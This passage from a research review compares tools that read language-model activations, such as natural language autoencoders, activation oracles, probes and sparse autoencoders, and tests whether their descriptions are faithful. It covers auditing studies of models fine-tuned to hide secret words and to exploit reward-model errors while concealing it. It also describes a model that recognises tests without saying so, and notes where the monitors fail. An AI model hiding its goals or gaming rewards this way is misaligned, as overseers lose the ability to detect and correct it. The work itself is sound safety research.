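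The NLA kept getting better at naming secret words and injected concepts for most of the training, but it made no further progress at inferring a blogger's age or detecting whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, possibly because the activations contain little about either. The best time to stop training therefore depends on what an auditor wants to find, and the FVE doesn't indicate when that is.

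An NLA can also describe what fine-tuning has changed. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) subtracted an original model's activations from those of copies fine-tuned to hide a secret word. The NLA's descriptions of these differences revealed the word for most of the copies. Further reinforcement learning on such differences improved the results for copies left out of that training.

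### The cost of training and use

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used reinforcement learning to raise the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 for the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. The reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs, or about 576 GPU-hours. Training an activation oracle for the much smaller Qwen3-8B took about 10 GPU-hours.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLA also takes a lot of compute to use, because it writes around 500 tokens for each activation. Describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens of output, and they consider it impractical to do this for much longer transcripts. Auditors have to choose which positions to read, and may miss the ones that matter.

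In *NLA explanations can be shortened without harming …*, a small length penalty shortened the descriptions of a Qwen3-8B NLA by about 40 per cent and lowered the FVE by only 0.015. A still smaller penalty shortened them by 28 per cent with almost no change in FVE.

Describing many positions at once saves more work. Bazzani and Mossing trained an NLA on averages of up to 256 neighbouring activations, so that one description can cover a whole passage. Whether this works depends on how widely the information is spread across positions. In one test, Qwen invented a record after a tool had failed. Signs of this were present throughout the invented passage, and averaging made them easier to detect until the averaging window grew longer than the passage. In another test, signs of a secret word were concentrated at the start of the model's reply, so any averaging diluted them.

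People who can't train their own NLAs can use Anthropic's for free on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders*). The default limit is 120 requests an hour, each for up to 16 tokens, so a 10,000-token transcript would take more than five hours.

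## Tests of whether a description comes from the vector and is true of it

Suppose a target language model processes a phrase about New Zealand's fifty-cent coin, and a verbaliser given its activations correctly names the country's currency. The activations may contain the answer, but the verbaliser is also a language model, so it may have recovered only the words "New Zealand" from them and supplied the dollar from its own knowledge. In that case, we learn nothing from the answer about the target model beyond its input, which we already had.

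In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a verbaliser's success depends on privileged information. They define this as information that can be obtained from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model.

### The same questions without the activations

Li and colleagues tested two methods. The first fine-tunes a verbaliser on Pan and colleagues' questions and gives it the activations for the whole text. The second, Patchscopes, inserts a single activation into a copy of the target model that has not been fine-tuned. Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B each served as both target and verbaliser.

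The questions came from six sets of facts used in earlier verbaliser studies. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in its first 20 tokens. As a control, the researchers gave the same model the original text and the question as an ordinary prompt, with no activations and no further training.

| Question | Trained verbaliser | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
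| Country a food comes from | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Position an athlete plays | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Sport an athlete plays | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Company behind a product | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Average, Llama | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Average, Ministral | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

On average, the activations gave no advantage. The trained verbaliser was reliably better on the two athlete questions with Llama, but this may be because it answers briefly, while the ordinary model often uses up its 20 tokens before reaching the answer. Patchscopes did worst, even though with Llama it had 32 attempts per question, one for each layer of the copy, and got credit if any was right. Its average rose from 0.38 to 0.49 when the researchers ran the same test sequentially instead of in parallel, so small differences in its scores mean little.

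A verbaliser can pass these tests without privileged information because the questions concern facts that both models have learned and the activations contain the input almost word for word. Li and colleagues trained another copy of Llama to rebuild the text from all of its layer 15 activations, which it did almost exactly. An ordinary Llama then answered the questions from the rebuilt text and again averaged 0.64. Much less of the text can be rebuilt from a single activation, and one such reconstruction changed a phrase about a team moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005 to one about moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005.

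A verbaliser that worked by rebuilding the text would score just as well on these benchmarks, so they can't show whether the trained verbaliser works that way.

The question can also override what is in the activations. When the researchers asked about the New Zealand coin and added that the currency must be the shekel, the trained verbaliser answered that it was "indeed the Shekel".

### People that only the target has learned about

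To test whether the answers reflect the target's knowledge or the verbaliser's, Li and colleagues invented 72 people and fine-tuned the target, but not the verbaliser, on 500 biographies and interviews about each. The target then processed a sentence such as "My name is Mohammad Aziz", and the verbaliser had to name one of six attributes, such as his country or favourite food. They made three versions of the data. The scores below are for the person's country, with Llama.

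| Version | Example | Trained verbaliser | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Mohammad Aziz is from Pakistan and likes cricket | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz is from France and likes skiing | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Fantasy | Gravos Brixuna is from Veloria and likes Zephyrball | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On the fantasy version, both the trained verbaliser and Patchscopes scored zero for all six attributes. The fine-tuned target model got 50 to 92 per cent right when prompted directly, depending on the attribute.

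The researchers also compared the answers about the shuffled target with the original, plausible facts, and 94 per cent of the trained verbaliser's answers about countries matched. It usually gave the country that fitted the name, even though the target had learned a different one.

Li and colleagues conclude that verbalisers often report their own knowledge. This is likely, but there is another possible explanation. A target that has learned that Mohammad Aziz is French may still represent his name as typically Pakistani, so "Pakistan" could be true of the activation but false of what the target learned. The learned facts may also be missing from the activations after "My name is …", since the target had recalled them in response to different prompts. In a related test with 200 invented people and at most ten possible answers per attribute, a linear probe averaged only 0.25, about the same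 as the trained verbaliser, so the facts were hard to extract by either method.

The reverse experiment leaves less room for other explanations. The researchers fine-tuned the verbaliser on invented people and gave it activations from an ordinary Llama that had no information about them, so the activations couldn't contain the answers. The verbaliser still averaged 0.27, compared with 0.24 when the target did have the information. Guessing among ten answers accounts for some of both scores, but whether the target had the information made no visible difference.

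These results come from models with 8 billion parameters and a verbaliser trained on one narrow dataset. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles, which were trained more broadly, recovered some shuffled facts, and oracles have also output secret words that were available only from the activations. So verbalisers can convey privileged information, though much less reliably than the older benchmarks suggest.

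### One account against eight rivals

A description can depend on the vector and still contain false claims. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested whether reconstruction would reveal such claims. Training a natural language autoencoder (NLA) compares each reconstruction with a single activation and does not compare true descriptions with false ones. Denamganaï therefore expected reconstruction to show which activation a description came from, but not to distinguish a true description from a similar false one.

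The test used one released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and 40 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats. For each conversation, the NLA's own description of an activation near the end counts as the true account, and goes into a line-up with up to eight rivals. A person would be too slow to judge them all, so the NLA's reconstructor serves as a surrogate monitor. It converts each account c into a vector ĥ(c), and the account's score is

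s(c) = cos(ĥ(c), h)

where h is the real activation. The result for a line-up is the share of rivals that score below the true account. If five out of eight do, it is 5/8 = 0.625, and guessing would average 0.5.

To make the hardest rival descriptions, another model changed one claim in the description and kept at least 96 per cent of the words. In one example, "trademark" became "copyright" and the other eight claims stayed the same. The new content had to be absent from the conversation, and a judge model had to confirm that the meaning had changed.

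Denamganaï registered predictions before running the experiments. Two held and two failed.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| The true account beats accounts of other conversations | Held: it won all 320 comparisons |
| It does little better than chance against rivals with one false claim, and the 95 per cent interval includes 0.5 | Held: 0.602, with an interval from 0.471 to 0.728 |
| False but fluent rivals are harder to reject than accounts with swapped words | Failed: they were easier, by 0.145, 0.099 and 0.143 for one, two and four changed claims (p = 0.048, 0.096 and 0.075) |
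| Rewording by an outside model badly damages the reconstruction | Failed: the median damage was 2.1 per cent of the distance to another conversation's account |

The first two results differ greatly. A rival description with a false claim identified its own activation among the 40 about 95 per cent of the time, as often as the original did.

The second prediction was easy to satisfy, however, because a small sample gives a wide interval. The result comes from 35 conversations, and 119 of the 320 slots for one-claim rivals stayed empty. The interval, from 0.471 to 0.728, is compatible with no ability to reject false claims or a moderate one. The third result suggests a weak ability, because the score for false claims was 0.602, while six ways of swapping words without deliberately changing a checkable claim all scored between 0.480 and 0.509, though the intervals overlap.

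The fourth result makes it unlikely that the NLA relies on a private code. Such a code would have made the comparison with rival accounts written by another model harder to interpret. However, 5 per cent of the rewordings did more than a quarter as much damage as substituting another conversation's account.

Geometry explains why one false word costs so little. The reconstruction of the original description already misses the activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one word moves the reconstruction by about 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to that error. For an exact right angle, the new error would be

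arccos(cos 22° × cos 1.6°) ≈ 22.06°

which is an increase of about 0.06 degrees, the same as the average measured for one-claim rivals. Light rewording that kept every claim true increased the error by 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much. The score therefore penalises a true account in different words more than a false account in nearly the same words.

The biggest weakness is that Denamganaï assumes the NLA's own description is true. Lek and colleagues found no support in the text for most checkable claims from Anthropic's NLA for the same model. If a rival description replaces one false claim with another, there is no reason to prefer the original, so a score of 0.5 is correct. Checking each claim against the conversation before altering it would remove this problem.

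Denamganaï also calls the surrogate's performance an upper bound for a human monitor, since the surrogate has access to the real activation and was trained alongside the verbaliser. But the cosine may discard useful information. A small classifier trained on the reconstructor's output distinguished original descriptions from reworded ones with a score of 0.903, compared with 0.533 for the cosine. Nobody has yet tried that classifier on the false rivals. The line-ups also test only claims about the conversation, which a monitor could check by reading it. They do not show whether reconstruction can expose a false claim about the model's plans.

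### Picking out a state and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction can't establish claims of this last kind, however well it works. Their argument has four premises:

1. Reconstruction rewards a description for helping the reconstructor recover the activation.
2. For this, the description has to pick out the activation, but doesn't have to give its role in the model.
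3. A description can pick out an activation and be wrong about its role.
4. An explanation is faithful only if the activation really has the role it describes.

A high reconstruction score therefore doesn't make a description a faithful explanation. In their example, a state "fires on words like 'sorry' and 'unfortunately'" and is also described as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to recover the vector. If so, deleting the second part doesn't lower the score. Replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class changes the score only to the extent that the new words change the reconstruction.

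The third premise needs the most support, and earlier experiments provide some. The NLA that Zhang and Turner started on false summaries reconstructed activations well despite its false claims. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions, deleting a false claim hurt reconstruction more if the claim was related to the text than if it was unrelated, as Šekrst and Geld point out. We would expect this if the score rises with closeness in meaning and truth helps only because true claims tend to be closest. But these experiments concern claims about the text, so they support the premise about roles only indirectly.

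The distinction between identifying a state and explaining it is also less clear than the example suggests. "The model plans to end the line with 'rabbit'" does both, and a true statement about a plan may well be the best way to recover the vector. So although a good score isn't proof that an explanation is correct, the argument doesn't show that most explanations are wrong.

Editing a description can change a model's behaviour. When researchers changed "reward" to "penalty", the model gave more odd numbers, which suggests that the description captured what the model's internal state does. Šekrst and Geld accept that the edit reaches a part of the activation space that affects the answer. They object that the state could be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions, or a tendency to give certain outputs, and that the edit would have the same effect in all three cases.

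The reply is still partly right. The experiment favours "reward" over "an estimate of the reader's social class", since the latter wouldn't predict more odd numbers. But this evidence comes from the model's behaviour, and the reconstruction score adds nothing to it. Asking the steered model which numbers its instructions reward could separate some of the remaining possibilities. Its answer should change if the edit changed how the model represents the rule, but not if the edit only made it more likely to produce odd numbers.

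Šekrst and Geld take their standard from an experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers replaced an internal feature for Texas with one for California, and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. If the feature had not represented Texas, the swap should have failed.

For NLAs, they suggest an easier version of the same check. An analyst edits the description's claim about the state's role, then runs the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. If the two resulting vectors are the same, the reconstruction score doesn't support the claim. If they differ, the analyst steers the model with the difference and compares its behaviour with what the claim predicts. This only works if the claim predicts something observable, and an auditor who suspects a hidden objective often has no such claim.

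### Withholding a film's or a user's vector

The same two checks apply to film and user embeddings, although most of what follows is inference. For a film, the closest equivalent of the text-only control is to give an ordinary language model the plot and reviews used to compute the embedding and ask it the questions ELM answers. That model would probably do at least as well as ELM, because the embedding loses some of the text. ELM could still be describing the vector accurately, but nobody would need it for a film whose reviews are available. Its advantage would have to come from points in the space where no film exists.

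To withhold a film's vector from ELM itself, one would replace it with the average film vector or another film's vector. This test would also provide the missing baseline for semantic consistency.

For a user, the control is to give a language model the list of films and ratings instead of the user's vector. Lei and colleagues made a similar comparison with purchase histories. Their model predicted the recommender's choices better from the user's vector than from the titles, but gave worse explanations. Passing the control on predictions therefore doesn't show that the accompanying text is reliable.

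Artificial users could serve the same purpose as the people with shuffled facts. One such user might love horror and children's musicals and dislike everything else. A profile based on the vector should mention both tastes, while one based on typical horror fans might replace the musicals with thrillers. The vector may blur such an unusual combination, so a fair test would compare the profile with the recommender's predictions for that user.

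### A false ending with a high score

A constructed example shows how a film description could keep a high semantic consistency despite a false detail. In the film, a retired boxer coaches a shy girl, who wins a chess tournament. The encoder in this example produces three numbers. The first measures how much the text is about a mentor and a pupil, and the second measures how much it is about chess. The third is small, and is positive if the main character wins and negative if she loses. The film's vector is (7, 7, 1).

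| Text | Its vector | Cosine with the film |
|---|---|---|
| The boxer coaches the girl, and she wins | (8, 6, 1) | 0.99 |
| The same text, but she loses | (8, 6, −1) | 0.97 |
| A true account that dwells on the friendship | (9, 4, 1) | 0.93 |
| A different film, about a lonely chess champion who wins | (1, 9, 1) | 0.78 |

For the second row, the dot product is 7 × 8 + 7 × 6 − 1 = 97, and dividing by the two lengths, √99 and √101, gives 0.97. The text with the wrong ending scores much higher than the description of another film, and higher than a true account with a different emphasis. Someone who sees only the 0.97 has no reason to doubt the ending.

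This is an inference from how the cosine works, using invented numbers, not a result reported for ELM. A line-up could measure how often this happens with real embeddings. The true accounts should be plots written by people, so that their truth doesn't depend on ELM, and each rival should change one fact that matters to a viewer. If the true plot scored higher than a rival only about half the time, high semantic consistency would not be evidence that a description gets facts of that kind right.

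A test of user profiles would have to use the text-based ranker instead of the reconstructor. An experimenter could change "dislikes comedies" to "dislikes westerns" in a profile and check whether the ranking then fits the user's real ratings less well.

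## Comparison with probes, maps and sparse autoencoders

Readers can notice a verbaliser's false claims because they are written out in fluent prose. The older tools' failures are easier to miss because a score or scatter plot contains no explicit claim.

### Failures of the older tools

A concept vector depends on the analyst's choice of examples and layer. TCAV's significance test refits the vector against many sets of random pictures, which can reject a vector that is mostly noise but not one that represents the wrong concept. For example, if most of the pictures chosen to show stripes also show grass, every refit will mix stripes with grass, and the scores will still look consistent.

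*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) describes this entanglement and two other problems. Vectors for the same concept can be inconsistent between layers, and they can depend on where in a picture the concept appears. Non-linear operations between layers are enough to cause the inconsistency. Suppose the next layer replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding 1 to an activation of 2 raises the next layer's output by 1, but adding 1 to an activation of −3 changes nothing, so no single vector added in the later layer has the same effect for both inputs.

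A direction can also work on one dataset and fail on another. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues fine-tuned a model to put the sign § in its answer whenever it takes a prompt to be a test. One direction they used to predict the sign from earlier activations came from contrasting prompts about evaluation with prompts about real use. Its AUROC (0.5 is chance) was 0.93 on BBH, a set of reasoning puzzles, but between 0.44 and 0.49 on three other datasets. The BBH prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and the first word alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.97. The direction may therefore have picked up the format of the prompt.

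Maps such as t-SNE and UMAP have a more basic problem, because a plane has too little room. Suppose 100 films are all equally far apart in the embedding space, which is possible with 99 or more dimensions. Scale the map so that the closest pair is 1 apart, and draw a disc of radius 0.5 around each film. The discs don't overlap. If D is the longest distance on the map, they all fit inside a circle of radius D + 0.5 around any one film, so

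100 × 0.5² ≤ (D + 0.5)²

and D is at least 4.5. Some pair of films must look at least 4.5 times as far apart as another, although all pairs are equally similar.

In *The Specious Art of Single-Cell Genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) studied such maps of gene activity in single cells. They found the distortions so extensive that they consider the maps counterproductive for exploring data. They also fitted cells to the outline of an elephant, and this layout preserved some properties of the data about as well as the standard maps did.

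Probes can find information that the model isn't using. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned 20 copies of Qwen3-8B, each to hide one of five words ("leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book"). A linear probe identified the hidden word almost perfectly, even when the prompt was about something unrelated and answering it didn't require the word.

The probe may not have detected the word. Each word had only four fine-tuned copies, and activations from the same copies appeared in both the training and test data. Fine-tuning changes a model in many small ways, so the probe could have learned to recognise each copy and associate it with its word. Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge this. Testing the probe on a copy left out of its training would help show which explanation is right.

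Sparse autoencoders can lack an entry for the concept an auditor needs, and their labels can be wrong. Karvonen and colleagues had GPT-5 mini label 20,000 entries at each of three layers of Qwen3-8B. They scored each label by how well it predicts which texts activate the entry, and kept those that scored above 80 per cent. About one in four failed, leaving about 15,000 labels per layer. The labelling cost about $1,000.

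A sparse autoencoder's gaps in coverage depend partly on its training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an earlier study by Bricken and colleagues in which automated auditors looked for a model's hidden motive. The auditors could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data lacked the documents that instilled the motive.

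### Activation oracles on four auditing tasks

Karvonen and colleagues compared their oracles with white-box tools, which read or change a model's internals, and black-box tools, which use only prompts and answers. Three of the four tasks involve models that keep a secret. For these, they used Cywiński and colleagues' published results for five tools of each kind. In the fourth, an automated investigator must work out what a model was fine-tuned on.

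| Task | Oracle | Best other white-box tool | Type of tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a secret word | 21% | 4% | Logit lens |
| Name the user's gender, which the model denies knowing | 97% | Lower | Sparse autoencoder |
| State a hidden instruction | 59% | 52% | Logit lens |
| Identify the subject of fine-tuning | About 2 out of 5 | About 2 out of 5 | Activation Difference Lens |

The logit lens applies a model's final step to an activation from an earlier layer, which gives a score for each word in the model's vocabulary. The Activation Difference Lens subtracts the original model's activations from those of its fine-tuned version, then uses Patchscopes and steering to identify what changed.

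The large lead on the secret word is good evidence that an oracle can extract information the logit lens misses. It is less clear how much of the lead comes from the method itself. An oracle trained only on Pan and colleagues' questions was within the margin of error of the best white-box tool on all three secrets, so the clear lead required broader training. Its score on the user's gender also fell from 91 per cent with the best learning rate to 65 per cent with the second best.

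The hidden instruction is easier to uncover than it sounds, because it appears in the prompt in base64, a standard encoding that anyone can reverse. An oracle might recover the encoded text from the activations and decode it without learning anything about the target's reasoning. Karvonen and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 reduce the oracle's conversational answers to the short phrases that the scoring required.

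On the fourth task, the oracle's main advantage over the Activation Difference Lens was convenience. The oracle needed only one fixed question, while users of the Lens have to tune the steering strength, which takes about 100 trial outputs. Both scored slightly better than the black-box methods, and probably about as high as was possible with these models.

Black-box methods were competitive with the oracles at uncovering the secrets. The best one had the model complete a user's message that began with words like "The secret is". The oracles equalled or beat it on only two of the three tasks. In an informal test on a single answer about the film *Her*, an oracle flagged three statements as doubtful, including two of the answer's three errors. Asking the model follow-up questions worked about as well.

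### A word that the oracle doesn't report

Bersia and Gaintseva trained oracles on activations from the original Qwen3-8B and from the copies with hidden words, then tested each oracle on the copies. The oracles trained on the original model did better than those trained on the copies' own activations, which an auditor might not expect. The table shows average results for copies that had learned to give hints without saying the word and whose fine-tuning data contained no ordinary chat.

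| Oracle trained on | Names the word | Names it or something close |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A copy hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A copy hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

The first row shows that the activations contain the word. All three kinds of oracle read activations from the same copies, so missing information can't explain a failure in the last row.

Training on a copy with a different word lowers the score from 94 to 71 per cent, so part of the loss is general and the rest is specific to the word. Bersia and Gaintseva confirmed the word-specific effect with models that hid both "leaf" and "moon". The oracle trained on a "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the "moon" oracle did the reverse.

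A likely explanation is that almost every activation in an oracle's training set carried a trace of the same word, while the correct answers didn't depend on it. The oracle could lower its loss by learning to ignore the trace. Bersia and Gaintseva didn't test this directly, but they looked for the point where the word gets lost.

- A linear probe on the oracle's own activations, three layers before the end, identified the hidden word far more often than the one time in five expected by chance. This probe too might have recognised the copy and not the word.
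- The logit lens, applied to the same activations, often ranked the word poorly. Compared with the oracle for the original model, the ranking got much worse in the later layers.
- Switching off the oracle's fine-tuning in layers 18 to 23 raised the probability of the word more than switching it off anywhere else. Removing it from the early layers didn't help.

The last result is the most convincing because the probability of the actual word rises. This suggests that the word reaches the oracle's middle layers and that fine-tuning those layers keeps it out of the answer.

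Bersia and Gaintseva report that these oracles often remained confident when they chose the wrong word, so a filter that keeps only confident answers could keep wrong ones.

For models trained to refuse questions about the word, all the oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller. The study covers only one model family and five words, but it gives auditors a reason to train an oracle on an earlier version of a model they suspect. If the model learned its secret during its original training, there may be no clean version.

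*Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for detecting sabotage and deception, raises the concern that an oracle may be less resistant to collusion than a probe because it shares most of its machinery with the model it reads. The study used an oracle only as a second reading of models that deny having a hidden goal, and it doesn't treat the result as a fair comparison with the probe.

### A model with unspoken evaluation awareness

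The model that puts § in its answers allows a broader comparison. Donnelly and colleagues wanted a label showing whether the model took each prompt for a test, even when its written reasoning didn't mention one. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that use § as this label, then trained it to use § without writing about tests in its reasoning.

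The sign depends on what the model is told about its situation. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the model used it for 5 per cent of prompts. The rate rose to 94 per cent when the instructions said the model was being evaluated and fell to zero when they said it wasn't.

However, the sign represents only one kind of awareness. The model used it more often on prompts that the original Qwen had described as test questions, but slightly less often on prompts where Qwen had suspected that someone was testing its behaviour. A tool could therefore fail to predict the sign and still detect the second kind of suspicion, which matters more for safety tests.

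Donnelly and colleagues compared ten linear probes and directions, 22 ways of using the Jacobian Lens, and an activation oracle. The Jacobian Lens is like the logit lens but replaces the model's remaining layers with an average linear approximation. The researchers built every tool from the original Qwen, so none had learned what the sign meant. The table gives AUROCs for activations recorded just before the model begins to reason.

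| Method | WildChat | BBH | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best trained probe | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Direction from contrasting prompts | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Jacobian Lens, best word list | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Jacobian Lens, Anthropic's version | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Activation oracle, best question | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
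| Same question, oracle training switched off | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.36 |

The four directions from contrasting prompts, including the one shown, had medians between 0.45 and 0.56, and the worst trained probe had a median of 0.48. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that no method is reliable, and the Triggers column alone supports this.

Even the better medians somewhat overstate performance, because they come from the best version of each method, and the researchers chose the oracle's best version by its score on these same four datasets. BBH, whose prompts reveal the answer in their first word, also raises the medians considerably. Without BBH, the median falls to 0.66 for the Jacobian Lens, 0.56 for the oracle and 0.53 for the probe.

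In the last row, the untrained model's AUROC of 0.20 on BBH is well below chance, so its answers contain information but with the wrong sign. Reversing its answers on all four datasets would give a median of 0.64, slightly above the trained oracle's 0.63, but an auditor without labels wouldn't know to reverse them. Donnelly and colleagues also let the untrained model use the best of 18 ways of asking, which gave a median of 0.58, so the oracle's training added little in either comparison.

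Although the direction failed to predict the sign, steering with it changed how often the model used the sign. Adding the direction raised the rate on HarmBench from 5 to 41 per cent, and steering the opposite way lowered it to 0.2 per cent. Steering shows that later layers respond to a direction, but the model may not use that direction when it recognises a test without steering.

Timing may explain some of the failures, because the model might not recognise a test until after it starts to reason. But scores on WildChat and Triggers were also close to chance in the later parts of the reasoning. The study didn't include an NLA or a sparse autoencoder.

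### Anthropic's auditing contest

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared NLAs with sparse autoencoders on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had given a hidden motive. Those researchers had first trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 errors in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One supposed error was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these errors and conceal that it was doing so.

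An automated auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could question the model and use different sets of tools. It succeeded if its report established that the model had learned of these errors as a documented phenomenon. A report that found only a preference for chocolate in recipes did not count.

According to Anthropic, auditors without access to the training data won between 12 and 15 per cent of the time with an NLA, and less than 3 per cent without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read descriptions of its activations and found a phrase such as "known reward model biases".

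The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help in any setting. It had features for single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had trained both tools at the same layer, on general text that didn't include the invented documents.

The two tools still didn't start with the same information. The NLA began as a copy of the misaligned model, which had already been trained on the documents. When an activation contained only a hint of the Oxford study, the verbaliser might therefore have filled in the rest from that earlier training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the NLA had implicit knowledge of the documents, and think its own training helped bring this knowledge out.

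The source of the phrase about the Oxford study matters a lot when comparing how well the tools read activations, though it hardly matters to an auditor who only wants to find the motive. A good control would be to run the same NLA on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5. If the NLA still mentioned the study, the verbaliser's memory would be enough to explain the phrase.

The choice of layer also helped. The researchers placed the NLA just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a representation of reward-model errors. Explanations from NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model mentioned particular habits but not the reward model. An auditor investigating an unknown motive wouldn't have such earlier work to guide the choice of layer.

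When auditors could search all of the training data, the NLA still improved their results. When they could search only the data from the first stage, which included the invented documents, text search alone worked well and the NLA gave no benefit. Auditors often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. They did better with this smaller collection than with all the data, because with all of it they mostly searched the later stages.

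The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits that auditors found. It mainly helped them connect a habit they had already seen with the motive behind it.

### Using two kinds of tool together

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked whether active entries in a sparse autoencoder supported the claims in NLA descriptions. They report strong agreement, but say it is hard to measure precisely because the descriptions are often more specific than the entries. For example, an entry for royal history could support a description that names the wrong king. This agreement is therefore better evidence that a description has the right theme than that its details are correct.

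The methods can also do different jobs in the same investigation. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a code tool for a sum whose answer is 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it called the tool.

The researchers then used an attribution graph, which estimates how much each entry of a sparse autoencoder contributes to an output. An entry for "ends in 91" was active while the model read the original problem, and it influenced the final answer more than the entry for "ends in 92" that was active on the tool's result. The NLA had supplied a readable hypothesis, and the graph provided separate evidence about the cause.

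The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had registered the conflict, not that it had planned to deceive.

### Six questions about each tool

In the table below, C marks an answer based on a direct comparison between different kinds of tool, T marks one based on a test or measurement of that tool alone, and R marks one based on reasoning from how the tool works.

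| Tool | Can it assert what the vector doesn't hold? | Does it repeat under rewording or resampling? | Must someone name the concept first? | Can it find something unexpected? | Does it give causal evidence? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept vector | Yes, if its label is wrong (T) | Depends on examples and layer (T) | Yes (R) | No (R) | Yes, if steering with it changes behaviour (T) | Very low (R) |
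| Two-dimensional map | Yes, as false distances (T) | Layout can change with the random start (R) | No (R) | Yes, but a person must interpret it (R) | No (R) | Low (R) |
| Linear probe | Yes, if it learned a correlated cue (T) | Yes, once trained (R) | Yes (R) | No (R) | No (R) | Very low, plus labelled examples (R) |
| Sparse autoencoder | Yes, if a label is wrong (T) | Weights repeat, labels may not (R) | No (R) | Sometimes, but not the motive in Anthropic's contest (C) | Yes, if changing an entry changes behaviour (T) | Costly to train and label, cheap to run (R) |
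| Activation oracle | Yes, fluently (T) | Not reliably (T) | Not always, but the question suggests a topic (R) | Yes, sometimes (C) | No (R) | About 10 GPU-hours to train for an 8-billion-parameter model, plus a model run per answer (T) |
| NLA | Yes, often (T) | True claims recur across positions more than false ones (T) | No (R) | Yes, in 12 to 15 per cent of audits (C) | Only after an edit and steering (T) | About 576 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for a 27-billion-parameter model, plus about 500 tokens per activation (T) |

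Only three cells in the table are based on a direct comparison, and all three are about unexpected findings. The oracle's "sometimes" comes from the fine-tuning task, where it was asked an open-ended question. The question in the secret-word task already assumed that there was a secret word.

Torrielli and colleagues cite a finding by Jakkli and colleagues that half of an oracle's answers to open-ended questions are too generic to check. Auditors can ask repeatedly and look for something specific. The oracle tool in *AuditBench* (2026), a set of models with hidden behaviours, runs the same question five times at each position to get varied descriptions. This gives auditors more leads, but also more false claims to check.

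Probes take far less computation to run than oracles or NLAs. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, a probe needs about 8,000 multiplications and additions. A language model with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 16 billion for each token it reads or writes, so even a one-token answer takes about two million times as much computation. A company could run a probe on every token its model produces, and use an oracle or an NLA only on the passages that the probe flags.

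That plan would miss anything the probe wasn't trained to find. Linear tools may also miss information that a model stores non-linearly, which a verbaliser might be able to read. Conversely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a model may be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour, even when other tools can detect it.

No comparison of this kind seems to exist for film, trial or user embeddings. The ELM and ctELM papers compare their models with other systems that generate text, but not with a probe, a map or a sparse autoencoder.

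Clinical trials would be the easiest place to start. A researcher could train a linear probe to predict the patients' sex from the embeddings of the training abstracts, and have ctELM write an abstract for each of the 2,500 test embeddings. Checking the probe's predictions and ctELM's abstracts against the original abstracts would show which method recovers the sex more often. If the probe did much better, the embeddings would contain information that ctELM leaves out of its abstracts.
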